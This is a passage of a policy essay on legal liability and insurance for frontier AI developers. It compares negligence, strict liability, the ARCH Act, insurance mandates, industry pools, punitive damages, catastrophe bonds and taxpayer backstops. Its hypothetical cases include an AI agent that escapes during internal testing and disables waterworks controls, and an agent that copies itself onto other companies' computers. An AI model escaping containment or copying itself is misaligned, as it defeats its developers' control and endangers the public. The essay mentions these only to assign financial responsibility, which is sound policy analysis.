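Ramakrishnan opposes a general switch to strict liability for foundation models and would build on negligence instead, partly because negligence takes better account of benefits that the developer doesn't collect. Suppose a model helps researchers find a drug worth $10 billion to patients, and the developer earns $50,000 in fees. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm the model caused but collect only a tiny part of the benefit, so it might hold back a model that the world would be better off having. A court deciding a negligence case can consider the benefits when it asks whether releasing the model was reasonable.

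But courts may not be able to answer that question well. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, points out that under a negligence rule, judges and juries might have to decipher cutting-edge research before they could say what reasonable care was. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, consider rare failures that hurt many people at once. To set damages by fault, a court would need to know how likely the failure was and how likely it would have been with proper care. They prefer strict liability for such risks, which requires neither estimate, although they accept that it may discourage useful innovation.

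The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to the ARCH Act, would still have courts decide liability but would make the victims' case easier. Victims would have to show that the model was defective. Any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a sufficiently direct cause of the harm would then be jointly and severally liable. The court would divide the damages among the companies based on what each contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it knew about the model's risks, and how directly its actions led to the accident.

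Because developers hold the evidence, the companion bill would also require them to keep test results, incident reports and logs for at least six years after releasing a model. If relevant records were missing, the court could assume that they would have counted against the developer.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Trout's case for naming the developer depends partly on the economic idea that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. He cites Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, among others, for the claim that this tends to be the developer.

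What Buiten and colleagues conclude is more qualified. They agree that as AI systems become more autonomous, control moves from users to producers. But they add that the operator decides when to use a system and can watch it at work, so it should bear some of the liability. (Their research began as a report that received support or input from Google, Vodafone, a European consumer organisation and the Commission, according to the record of the published article by Buiten and colleagues.)

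AI agents make the qualification more important. The danger of an agent depends on which tools it can use, and the deployer usually chooses them. At the waterworks, the dosing company decides whether the agent can open a valve or only recommend opening it. The company also sets the maximum dose and decides whether a person must approve large changes, whether the outflow has an alarm, and who can give the agent instructions. A mechanical limit on the valve might cost a few thousand dollars and would work whatever was wrong with the model. To get the same protection from the model itself, the developer would have to make it reliable in unfamiliar plants.

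For other risks, the developer is clearly better placed to prevent harm. If a model will explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who phrases the question cleverly, the developer can fix it once for everybody, whereas several hundred deployers would each have to discover the weakness and build their own defence. The developer is also better placed to fix a fault that appears only in rare conditions, because a deployer cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. So the claim that developers are the least-cost avoiders seems right for dangerous knowledge and hidden faults, but wrong for many accidents that involve permissions.

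Often both the developer and the deployer need to take care. Buiten and colleagues give an example in which an accident that does €1 million of damage has a 5% chance of happening if either of two parties is careless, and a 3% chance if both are careful. Care by both therefore reduces the expected damage by €20,000. Suppose the developer's precautions cost €4,000 and the deployer's cost €14,000 (both figures are invented). The total of €18,000 is less than the €20,000 saved, so both companies should take them.

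Whether they do depends on the liability rule:

- If only the developer is liable, the deployer spends nothing. The developer's €4,000 would then be wasted, so it spends nothing either.
- If each pays half the damage, the deployer still spends nothing, because €14,000 of precautions would save it only €10,000 in expected damages.
- If the deployer pays 75% and the developer 25%, precautions save them €15,000 and €5,000. Both have a reason to take care, as long as each expects the other to do so.

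No legislature could write the 75% into a statute, because the costs differ for every product. Under a developer-only rule, the developer could solve the problem by paying the deployer €14,000 to take care, or by refusing to supply deployers that don't. Paying would bring its total spending to €18,000 and save it €20,000. But the developer would have to be able to check that the deployer was taking care. A developer that hosts the model can see the instructions the model receives and the actions it requests, but not whether the valve has a mechanical limit or whether the employee who approves each change reads it.

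Buiten and colleagues suggest a court could ask each party to prove it took care, and hold a party liable for the whole loss if it cannot. In the example, if one company took care and the other did not, the careless one would expect to pay 5% of €1 million, or €50,000. If both took care, they would share an expected loss of €30,000. Carelessness would therefore add at least €20,000 to either company's expected damages, which is more than its precautions cost. This rule may suit AI agents better than most products, because software can record every instruction, action and approval. It would help less in judging the developer's care, because people may disagree about how much testing was enough.

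Contracts can also divide the loss more precisely than a statute. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, would give developers, intermediaries and users wide freedom to allocate liability among themselves, except for third-party harm. They argue that more transparency and outside testing would help companies strike these bargains and use indemnities well. A law could follow this approach by fixing whom victims can sue and leaving the companies to share the cost afterwards. The ARCH Act's ban on indemnities would rule out the most direct way of sharing that cost.

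### Safety rules for deployers alone

Policymakers who do not want to burden developers sometimes propose regulating only the uses of AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how this could make AI less safe.

In the simplest version, a developer brings a product up to some level of safety and a deployer can then raise it further. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost is the square of the amount added. Suppose each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue and the companies share revenue equally. With no regulation, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer takes it to 0.50. Each earns

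0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875

Now a regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.40, which is below the product's current level of 0.50. The developer knows that if it spends nothing on safety, the deployer must reach 0.40 by itself or leave the market. The developer would then earn half of 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than before, so it stops investing. The deployer makes the entire investment in safety for a profit of only 0.04, and safety falls to 0.40.

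Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect in every version of this simple model in which both companies receive part of the revenue. A strong enough standard avoids it, and standards for both companies can make both better off. If the developer must reach 0.50 and the finished product 1.00, each company earns 0.25, and the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation. Neither company would have invested this much on its own, because it could not trust the other to do its part.

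The result is about regulation and does not prove that developers should be liable. The model contains no accidents, victims, damages or bankruptcies. Safety is profitable in the model because it increases revenue, an assumption that is least realistic when the harm falls on third parties.

Still, negligence resembles a safety standard in that a deployer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts demanded only a little care from deployers and none from developers, developers might cut back in the way the model predicts. Under strict liability, no level of care frees a deployer from paying, so a deployer that could afford to pay for every accident would always gain from a safer AI model and should be willing to pay more for one. How strongly that would influence the developer depends on whether deployers can tell which AI models are safer.

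### Four accidents under each rule

Four hypothetical cases show where the rules differ. In the first, a criminal subscribes to a developer's own chatbot and uses its help to attack a regional water supply. In the second, a dosing company gives an AI agent control of the chemicals and removes the need for human approval, against the developer's written advice, and the agent poisons the water. In the third, a small company downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and sells access to it, and a customer uses it for the same attack as in the first. In the fourth, a developer is testing an unreleased agent when it escapes onto the internet and disables the waterworks' controls.

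The table shows who would owe victims compensation if each accident killed several hundred people, enough to meet every threshold. The deployer column assumes that whoever operates the system is strictly liable, as the European Parliament proposed.

| Accident | Developer alone (Trout) | ARCH Act (Tsalidis) | Deployer | Courts apportion fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse of the developer's service | Developer | Developer | Developer, as operator of the service | Criminal, and the developer if its safeguards were careless |
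| Excessive permissions | Developer | Developer, and the deployer if careless | Deployer | Mainly the deployer |
| Modified open-weight model | Unclear which developer | Original developer if the harm was foreseeable, and the modifier if careless | Company running the modified copy | Criminal, modifier, and the original developer if its release was careless |
| Internal testing | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer if careless |

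In court, the answers for the criminal attack would be less certain than they look in the table. The ARCH Act covers harm "caused by an AI model", and the developer would argue that the criminal caused it. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the bill gives help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, so the bill's supporters clearly want it to cover misuse. Adding a sentence about misuse to the bill would settle the matter. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that AI companies should remain responsible for misuse, by analogy with nuclear law, which holds operators liable for harm by outsiders when their security is inadequate.

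Apportioning fault could leave victims of a crime with very little in states where each defendant owes only its own share of the damages. If a jury assigned 90% of the fault to a penniless criminal and the rest to the developer, the victims could recover only a tenth of their loss.

The accident with excessive permissions is the strongest argument against making the developer alone liable. The dosing company saved a few salaries by removing human approval, and under Trout's rule it would owe the victims nothing. The developer could charge risky customers more or cut them off, but it might not learn what the company had done until after the accident.

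Under the ARCH Act, the victims could sue the dosing company for negligence. They would have little reason to do so if the developer could pay in full, so the dosing company's incentive to take care would depend on whether the developer could recover from it afterwards. The only recovery the bill expressly allows is from other developers. Ordinary tort law might also let the developer recover from the dosing company, since the bill preserves the deployer's liability under other laws. A legislature could easily remove the doubt by giving developers recourse against careless deployers.

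Channelling liability to the deployer would assign the cost of this accident to the right party, but victims might get almost nothing if the deployer were a software company with a $5 million insurance policy. A big utility or bank that made the same mistake could pay far more. Deployer liability therefore makes most sense as an addition to the developer's liability, at least until deployers are required to show that they can pay.

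Exclusive liability is hardest to apply when someone has modified the model, because the law must choose one company and Trout does not say which. If the law chooses the original developer, that company pays for changes it did not make and cannot undo, since nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. If it chooses the modifier, victims can sue only a company with a few employees, and everyone with money is immune.

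The ARCH Act would let victims hold the original developer liable for foreseeable harm. Developers know that people remove safeguards from open models, so a court would probably find this attack foreseeable. The modifier would escape the Act's strict liability unless it had also carried out a training run above the 10^26 threshold, but victims could still sue it for negligence.

The companion product liability bill would treat the modifier as the manufacturer if it had made a "substantial alteration" that caused the harm. The term excludes routine fine-tuning and changes that the developer should have known the release would make possible. The original developer would have to prove that the modifier should be treated as the manufacturer. Removing safeguards would rarely qualify as a substantial alteration, but teaching a model a new and dangerous skill might. This division seems sensible,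 although it would make releasing powerful open weights a serious financial risk. Some developers would stop doing it, which could be good or bad depending on how dangerous the models are.

If only whoever runs the modified copy were liable, victims would first have to find them. They might be an anonymous group, or a company in a country that will not enforce the judgment. The original developer would probably not count as a backend operator, because it provides no continuing support for the copy.

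The rules differ least on internal testing, where the developer both built and ran the system. The ARCH Act expressly treats development and training, as well as release, as abnormally dangerous. Under negligence alone, victims would still have to prove that the developer was careless in containing the system.

The real break-ins of 2026 would fall below the ARCH Act's thresholds, since nobody died and the stolen data was, in Porcaro's words, "fairly benign". Trout's definition might include them as near misses. Porcaro would like courts to treat such testing as ultrahazardous, but he admits they have traditionally reserved this category for activities that threaten physical harm. Ramakrishnan suggests letting people recover purely financial losses in negligence when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This would help the victims of a break-in, since breaking into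 a computer system seems a clear example of such behaviour.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests developers' models. The Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026) lists it among the organisations that announced serious containment failures last summer. If a model escaped from a government laboratory and caused a disaster, Trout's rule would apparently make the developer pay for the damage, even though it neither ran the test nor controlled the computers. Developers might then refuse to let outsiders test their models. Operator liability would make the laboratory pay, which in practice means the taxpayer.

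## Can AI companies be made to cover more than they own?

A law could make AI companies pay somewhat more than they own. It could force them to buy insurance or to cover one another's losses, or courts could charge them for disasters they risked but did not cause. Investors could also put up money in advance. But insurers currently offer AI companies at most hundreds of millions of dollars in coverage, and a catastrophe could cost hundreds of billions.

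### Compulsory insurance

The firm in the earlier worked example owns $200 billion and could cause an $800 billion disaster. Suppose a law caps its liability at $450 billion and requires it to prove that it can pay that much. The firm has to insure the other $250 billion. If the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and prices the policy accordingly, the firm behaves as if it owned $450 billion. It raises its spending on care from $1 billion to $2 billion, which lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.67%. A fair premium would be 0.67% of $250 billion, or about $1.7 billion a year.

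Nobody could sell that policy, because it would put at risk more than a third of the capital held by all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. The broker Aon estimated that capital at roughly $700 billion at the end of 2024, and it already has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and everything else reinsurers insure.

The policies on sale are tiny by comparison. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The same article quotes George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, who thinks the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its planned share sale that the whole insurance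 industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Trout proposes a much narrower mandate. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to insure, and only against named catastrophes, but each would need a policy of about $2 billion or more. The policy could not exclude risks that insurers usually refuse to cover, such as attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. If a broad mandate instead made thousands of companies buy perhaps $100 million of cover each, he expects that insurers would compete for the business but put little effort into studying the rare disasters those policies would cover.

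Trout would also stop developers from using a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive adds no outside money, and it is unlikely to challenge its owner. Large technology companies already have captives, and OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money to cover lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

Ordinary insurers might not sell the policies Trout wants. Based on conversations with people in the industry, he expects a few insurers would offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year, compared with the usual 0.05% to 0.5% for cyber insurance. He doesn't expect cover to be available much above $500 million. If a $2 billion policy were available at 6% to 10%, it would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

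He proposes that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They would pay premiums according to their risk and get back any surplus. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to cover them together through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price. The nuclear power industry already uses both arrangements.

A $2 billion policy would do little about a large firm's judgment-proof problem. In the worked example, it would increase what the firm could pay from $200 billion to $202 billion and raise its spending on care by only about $10 million. The policy would matter more to a start-up with few assets. For the largest developers, the case for Trout's mandate depends on whether the insurer would make them safer by inspecting them.

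### Would insurers make AI safer?

Trout compares insuring AI developers to insuring houses against fire. A homeowner who makes her house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but she gets no reward for that. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to invest in fire prevention. Similarly, an insurer that covered every frontier developer would benefit from safety research that competitors can copy. A strong supporter of liability, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, concedes that liability alone cannot make companies fund enough research of this kind.

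The insurer would have no past AI catastrophes to help it set a price. With billions at stake, it would have to work out how one might happen, test the models and insist on safeguards. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sees nuclear power as an encouraging precedent. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers were estimating one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be much more accurate than a government report's estimate of one per 20,000 years.

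Trout works for an AI insurer. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it, but his conclusions favour AI insurers.

Trout acknowledges that insurers have a mixed record on catastrophes. They had not priced in an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. The COVID-19 lockdowns surprised those that insured businesses against lost trade. Trout concludes that insurers price a rare risk fairly well only once they have thought of it. He would therefore require them to study possible AI disasters regularly, though this would help only with disasters that somebody can imagine.

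Cyber insurance is the strongest evidence against him. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers instead relied on long questionnaires, which could not show whether a company had set up its defences properly. A company might truthfully say that it required a second login step but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting prices by a customer's revenue and industry, so better security earned little or no discount.

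Insurers also had poor data. Companies hid incidents, and attackers changed their methods, so one year's claims were a weak guide to the next year's. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be at least as bad for AI, because even developers don't agree on how to make their models secure. They want governments to require audits, tests and incident reports now rather than wait another decade for insurers to do so.

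Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require certain defences before they sell a policy. Cyber insurance has also been profitable. In 2017, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums, even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion. He blames the later surge in claims on the pandemic.

But insurers can profit without making their customers any safer. Cyber insurers have protected themselves by keeping policy limits low and excluding many of the worst attacks. The design of Trout's mandate offers a better reply. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot afford to examine each one closely, but a mutual insurer with five or ten members, each with a $2 billion policy, could keep engineers at every company.

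Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz make a more general objection, which Trout discusses at length. Insurance itself makes people less careful, so an insurer that gets its customers to take a few precautions may only be undoing harm that the insurance caused. Insurers in a competitive market also have little reason to do more, because if one pays to make a customer safer, a competitor can offer that customer a lower price. A single mutual would not have this problem, and Abraham and Schwarcz accept that mutuals and specialist insurers do better than most.

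A monopoly insurer creates a different problem under negligence law. Courts often judge a company's care by what others in its industry do. An insurer that covers the whole industry might therefore prefer that no company raise the standard, because the others would then look careless. Insurers can also reduce what they pay by hiring good lawyers. Trout notes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers have kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. He thinks strict liability and compulsory disclosure would give insurers less to gain from this.

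Insurance would do little to change AI companies' behaviour if victims could rarely win a claim, because insurers would have little to pay and little reason to inspect the companies. Weil and Arnold criticised a draft report for California's government because it suggested that insurance could make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause even without liability.

Making victims' claims easier to win also has a cost. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that many victims already have health or other insurance, so if strict liability makes AI companies insure the same injuries, the public pays twice, through its own premiums and through the price of the product. He thinks the extra safety may not be worth it. The objection is strong for everyday injuries but weaker for a disaster, where the main question is how to find enough money to pay victims.

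### Should the law cap what developers owe?

A company's wealth already limits what it can lose, so a liability cap above that wealth need not reduce its reason to take care. Trout argues that if lawmakers set the cap well above what a developer could pay, and make the developer insure up to it, the developer has more at stake than before. The $450 billion cap in the worked example has this effect on a firm with $200 billion, but only because the example assumes that somebody will sell the insurance.

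An insurer also needs to know the most it might have to pay. Trout thinks that without a cap, premiums would be high enough to stop useful work. He adds that society gets benefits from AI that developers cannot charge for, which is a reason to keep their insurance affordable.

The same cap would weaken a richer company's incentive to prevent a disaster. A firm with $800 billion would spend $3 billion on precautions if it were liable for the whole disaster, but only $2 billion if its liability were capped at $450 billion. The chance of disaster would rise from 0.5% to 0.67%, and if one happened, victims would lose up to $350 billion that the company could have paid.

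This is a practical problem for the only figure Trout suggests, a $200 billion cap, which is already less than the net assets of some of the companies he wants to cover. He doubts that a much higher cap would make developers more careful, because he expects them to run out of worthwhile precautions and do less AI work instead. He gives no evidence that useful precautions run out at around $200 billion, and in the worked example firms keep buying safety well beyond that, though this follows from the formula chosen for the example.

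The public might also be better off with less AI work. The firm in the worked example was willing to release a product worth $5 billion even though its total expected cost was $9 billion. Full liability would keep that product off the market if the firm could pay.

Lawmakers could cap only the amount a developer must insure, and leave the developer liable for the rest with its own assets. The insurer would still know its maximum loss, and a rich developer would still have to pay in full. The developer would be less certain of what it might owe than under a cap on its total liability. But lawmakers have less need to offer such a cap than they did with nuclear power in 1957, because Alphabet and Microsoft already build AI without one.

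### Making competitors share the loss

Developers could also cover one another's excess losses without an insurer. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the other frontier companies pay whatever the responsible one cannot. He bases this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

If eight developers together had to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would owe about $1.9 billion, which large technology companies could easily pay. But in the worked example, the disaster leaves $600 billion unpaid once the firm has lost everything, and $15 billion would cover only 2.5% of that.

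Without a limit on contributions, the seven survivors would owe about $86 billion each. If one went bankrupt, the other six would owe up to $100 billion each, which might bankrupt the next weakest. State guaranty associations avoid this by limiting what members pay in a year and what most claimants can receive. An AI pool would need similar limits, so victims or the government would still bear some of the loss.

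Friedman would divide the bill among companies according to how risky each one is. He suggests a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a company's models and revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits, similarly charges riskier banks more. But Friedman's three measures mostly capture size. A developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same as before, just as most cyber insurers charged careful and careless customers alike. Careful companies would pay less only if the formula included something like audit results.

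In Friedman's simplest design, the responsible company pays first, and the others owe nothing until it has run out of money. This keeps moral hazard low because the company still loses everything it has. However, Friedman worries that this design could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. He therefore considers having the others start paying earlier, either once the company has paid a fixed sum or a percentage of what it could pay, or when a public authority decides they should.

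If the pool starts paying at too low a level of damage, it could make a disaster more likely. If it paid for everything above $50 billion, the firm in the worked example would have only $50 billion to lose, so it would spend nothing on care and the chance of disaster would double to 2%. Friedman suggests treating the pool's payment as a loan that the company must repay over time. That would restore much of the incentive to take care, as long as the company survived and could afford the repayments. If an authority had the power to make exceptions, a developer would also have every reason to claim that it was about to make a discovery.

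With the exhaustion trigger, the pool gives the responsible firm no new financial reason to be careful, so the pressure has to come from its competitors. In the worked example, the firm spends $1 billion on care and leaves a 1% chance of disaster, so its competitors together expect to pay $6 billion. If the firm spent $3 billion, they would expect to pay only $3 billion. The extra care would cost the firm $2 billion and reduce its own expected loss by only $1 billion. If its competitors gave it $1.5 billion to take that care, both the firm and its competitors would be better off.

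No competitor would pay for this alone, because each of the seven would save only about $430 million. They would have to act together, and competition law makes companies wary of doing so. For example, an agreement to test every model for another three months would also delay new products that customers want. American courts weigh the benefits of many such agreements against the damage to competition. Friedman thinks courts would allow genuine safety agreements, but he suggests writing an exemption into the law to remove the doubt.

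An antitrust exemption would need limits, because established developers could use it to demand expensive tests that a new competitor could not afford, or to learn about one another's unreleased products. Cooperating through a mutual may be safer. Federal law already exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules but still forbids boycotts, so Trout argues that a mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit an AI company. Friedman also expects developers to form mutuals, and notes that large American law firms have done so even though they compete for clients.

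He admits that the pool depends on victims being able to prove their case. If courts rarely hold any developer liable, the others have little reason to expect to pay. It would also be hard to collect under an American law from a foreign developer, whose models might be in use across the United States.

### Charging for disasters that did not happen

Some disasters would be too large for any pool or insurer to pay for. In the AXRP interview, Weil proposes charging companies for that risk earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents. Punitive damages come on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss, and courts normally use them to punish especially bad behaviour.

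Weil would use them to make a company pay for the larger disaster that it risked. A simplified version of his formula is

punitive damages per incident = (chance of the huge disaster × its cost) ÷ chance of a smaller incident

Suppose a developer releases an agent with a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. The same weakness has a 5% chance of causing a smaller incident, such as the agent copying itself onto other companies' computers and doing $100 million of damage. The punitive damages would be

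$1 billion ÷ 0.05 = $20 billion

Before release, the developer would expect to pay 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion, which equals the full expected harm (0.01% of $10 trillion). Under ordinary damages, a developer worth $200 billion could lose only that much in the $10 trillion disaster. It would therefore count the risk as 0.01% of $200 billion, or $20 million, and ignore 98% of the expected harm.

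Punitive damages for a smaller incident help prevent a disaster only if the same precautions would reduce the risk of both. Better containment might prevent both a minor escape by an AI agent and a catastrophic one, but stopping a chatbot from inventing someone's criminal record may do nothing to prevent an escape. Weil would therefore put most of the punitive damages on incidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. Even then, a developer might block the exact behaviour that led to the last lawsuit without fixing the underlying weakness. The scheme also fails if a dangerous model is unlikely to cause a smaller incident first.

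American law would need to change before courts could award punitive damages this large. Courts generally allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that the constitutional right to due process limits how far such damages can exceed the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. With ordinary damages of $100 million, an award of nine times that amount would be $900 million, less than a twentieth of the $20 billion in the example.

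Judges may sometimes consider harm that could have happened as well as harm that did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Nearly everyone who might have died in a $10 trillion disaster is outside the case. A legislature could avoid this problem by charging developers in advance for the risk, as Trout proposes for government cover.

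A second objection is that juries would have to guess. Weil's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether they could apply such a formula or would just pick a number that felt right. Weil replied that juries already put figures on pain and suffering. He added that their errors would not matter much if they were too high about as often as too low, because the developer responds to the average payment it expects.

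He would also ask the jury how much risk the developer should have seen when it released this particular system, which is a narrower question than whether AI will destroy humanity. The accident would be evidence, though jurors would have to avoid assuming that the risk was obvious just because the accident happened. Experts could still disagree enormously. If one put the chance of disaster at 0.001% and another at 0.1%, the damages in the example would be $2 billion by the first estimate and $200 billion by the second.

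Weil's reply about errors works only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award nothing or $40 billion, so the average is the correct $20 billion. A developer worth $30 billion would pay nothing half the time and $30 billion the other half, or $15 billion on average. Insurance could help in principle, but California and New York do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages.

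Weil would set the line between ordinary and punitive damages according to how much insurance a company could buy, starting with a low figure. A developer that proved it could buy $100 billion of cover would face ordinary damages up to that amount, and the formula for punitive damages would count only larger disasters. This would reward developers for finding insurance, even if little is available now.

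Victims of the huge disaster would normally get nothing from these payments. In the example, the $20 billion would go to companies that had lost $100 million. Some states already take a share of punitive damages, and a law could instead put the money into a fund for later victims. The developer would have the same reason to take care whoever received the money.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have more money than insurers, and some already bet on natural disasters through catastrophe bonds, putting up money that is paid out if a specified disaster happens. Reti and Weil propose the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral, and would pay the investors a yearly sum called a coupon. If no disaster met the bond's conditions before it expired, the investors would get their money back. Otherwise, some or all of the collateral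 would go towards compensation.

A bond's collateral would still be there if the developer went bankrupt, which makes a bond more dependable than a competitor's promise to contribute later. But the contract would need to require payment directly to victims, because lenders might claim the money first if it went to the bankrupt developer.

Choosing what triggers the bond is difficult. If it pays only after a court has awarded damages, it will pay for the right events, but victims could wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system taking control of more than a certain amount of computing power, would be quicker to establish but might not be a disaster. A third option is to pay when losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set total. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but a careful developer's bond could pay out because of another developer's carelessness.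 Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a technical failure moves the collateral into a protected account and a court later decides whether to release it.

The likely buyers are hedge funds and specialist funds that already hold catastrophe bonds. These investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely affects the rest of their investments. But an AI disaster would probably also lower AI companies' share prices. Some funds could offset this by betting against technology shares, but an ordinary pension fund that owns those shares might prefer not to buy.

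Reti and Weil estimate that investors would want 10% to 14% a year. They assume that a bond would lose 2% of its value in an average year, and that investors would want another four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is less than 1% of the $600 billion left unpaid in the worked example.

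The whole catastrophe bond market is small on that scale. Investors bought a record $25.6 billion of new bonds in 2025, mostly covering natural disasters (Infostart, *Egyre többen keresik a katasztrófakötvényeket*, 2026). Cyberattack bonds are the closest existing product to an AI bond, but as of early September 2026, nobody had issued a new one that year in the main American market for professional investors (Evans, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026).

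The need for collateral also limits how much cover bonds can provide. An ordinary reinsurer can promise more in total than it holds, because its customers are unlikely to all have disasters at once. A bond must be backed by a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on these bonds, makes this point about data centres in Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), and expects bonds to carry only part of the risk. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that insurers are considering bonds for data centres that would provide up to $1 billion each, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. These would cover damage to the building, but not the harm that a model running inside it might do to people.

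The coupon could still encourage safety. Reti and Weil propose that an independent body rate each developer's precautions, and that developers with poor ratings pay investors more. Like risk-based insurance, this works only if someone can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, regulators would learn that AI might be riskier than they thought. But investors might equally stay away because they had no idea how to judge the risk.

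### Making investors pay

Shareholders can normally lose only what they invested. A legislature could change this for AI catastrophes by making shareholders cover the damages a company can't pay, in proportion to their stakes. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company. Under this rule, if OpenAI had then gone bankrupt with $34 billion of damages unpaid, Microsoft would have owed about $9 billion, which it could afford. The rule would also have given Microsoft a strong reason to ask about safety before investing.

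The rule would be harder to apply once a company went public, because courts would have to collect from millions of small investors and pension funds. Rich shareholders could also sell their shares to foreign companies with few assets before a disaster, or invest through such companies from the start.

It is easier to make lenders bear some of the loss, because no one would have to sue them. A law could require a bankrupt developer to pay disaster victims before secured lenders. Lenders would then have a reason to check the developer's safety and charge more for a risky loan. But the law would only give victims a larger share of what the company had left, while a claim on Microsoft would bring in money from outside the company.

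## When should taxpayers carry the excess?

Taxpayers already carry part of the excess, because governments usually pay something after a disaster even if they never promised to. Congress can improvise that help afterwards or set the terms in advance. Setting them in advance can get money to victims sooner, and it lets the government charge developers for the cover and attach safety conditions. But if the cover is free or badly priced, it can make a disaster more likely.

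### Insurance without a policy

Eleven days after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed a law that gave American airlines $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to the insurance they carried. The airlines had never paid for this protection or been promised it.

Trout argues that no government can convincingly rule out taxpayer help after an AI catastrophe. Before a disaster, a government wants companies to believe it will refuse, so that they take care and buy insurance. Afterwards, refusing would leave injured people without compensation and could not undo the accident. Companies can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe the threat.

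In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might "backstop" borrowing for data centres, then said the company was not seeking this. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, responded that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would replace one that failed. That is believable if a single company cannot pay its debts, but less so if a disaster drives customers away from every developer at once, after hospitals and banks have come to depend on their models. Sacks was also talking about investors' losses, not about people injured by a faulty model.

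Economists call the resulting carelessness charity hazard. Trout describes it as the prospect of a bailout limiting what a company can lose. How much harm it does depends on whom the government rescues. The firm in the worked example owns $200 billion, could cause an $800 billion disaster and spends $1 billion on care. If the government pays victims the remaining $600 billion but lets the firm fail, the firm still loses everything it has, so it still spends $1 billion on care. If the firm instead expects a rescue that leaves its shareholders with $150 billion, it has only $50 billion to lose and spends nothing on care, as it would with an industry pool that starts paying too early.

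### What different promises do to care

If the government in the same example puts its promise in writing, and taxpayers cover everything above $200 billion at no charge to the firm, the firm still spends $1 billion on care. Taxpayers now bear the $6 billion of expected loss that used to fall on victims.

The same promise would act like a liability cap for a richer firm. A firm with $800 billion would cut its spending on care from $3 billion to $1 billion. Free cover therefore does less harm if it begins where each firm's money runs out than if it begins at the same figure for every firm.

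If the government covers the entire loss for a flat fee, the firm has no reason to spend anything on care, just as with an insurer that cannot observe it. The expected loss then rises to $16 billion a year. If officials had set the fee at $4 billion, expecting a careful firm, taxpayers would lose $12 billion a year on average.

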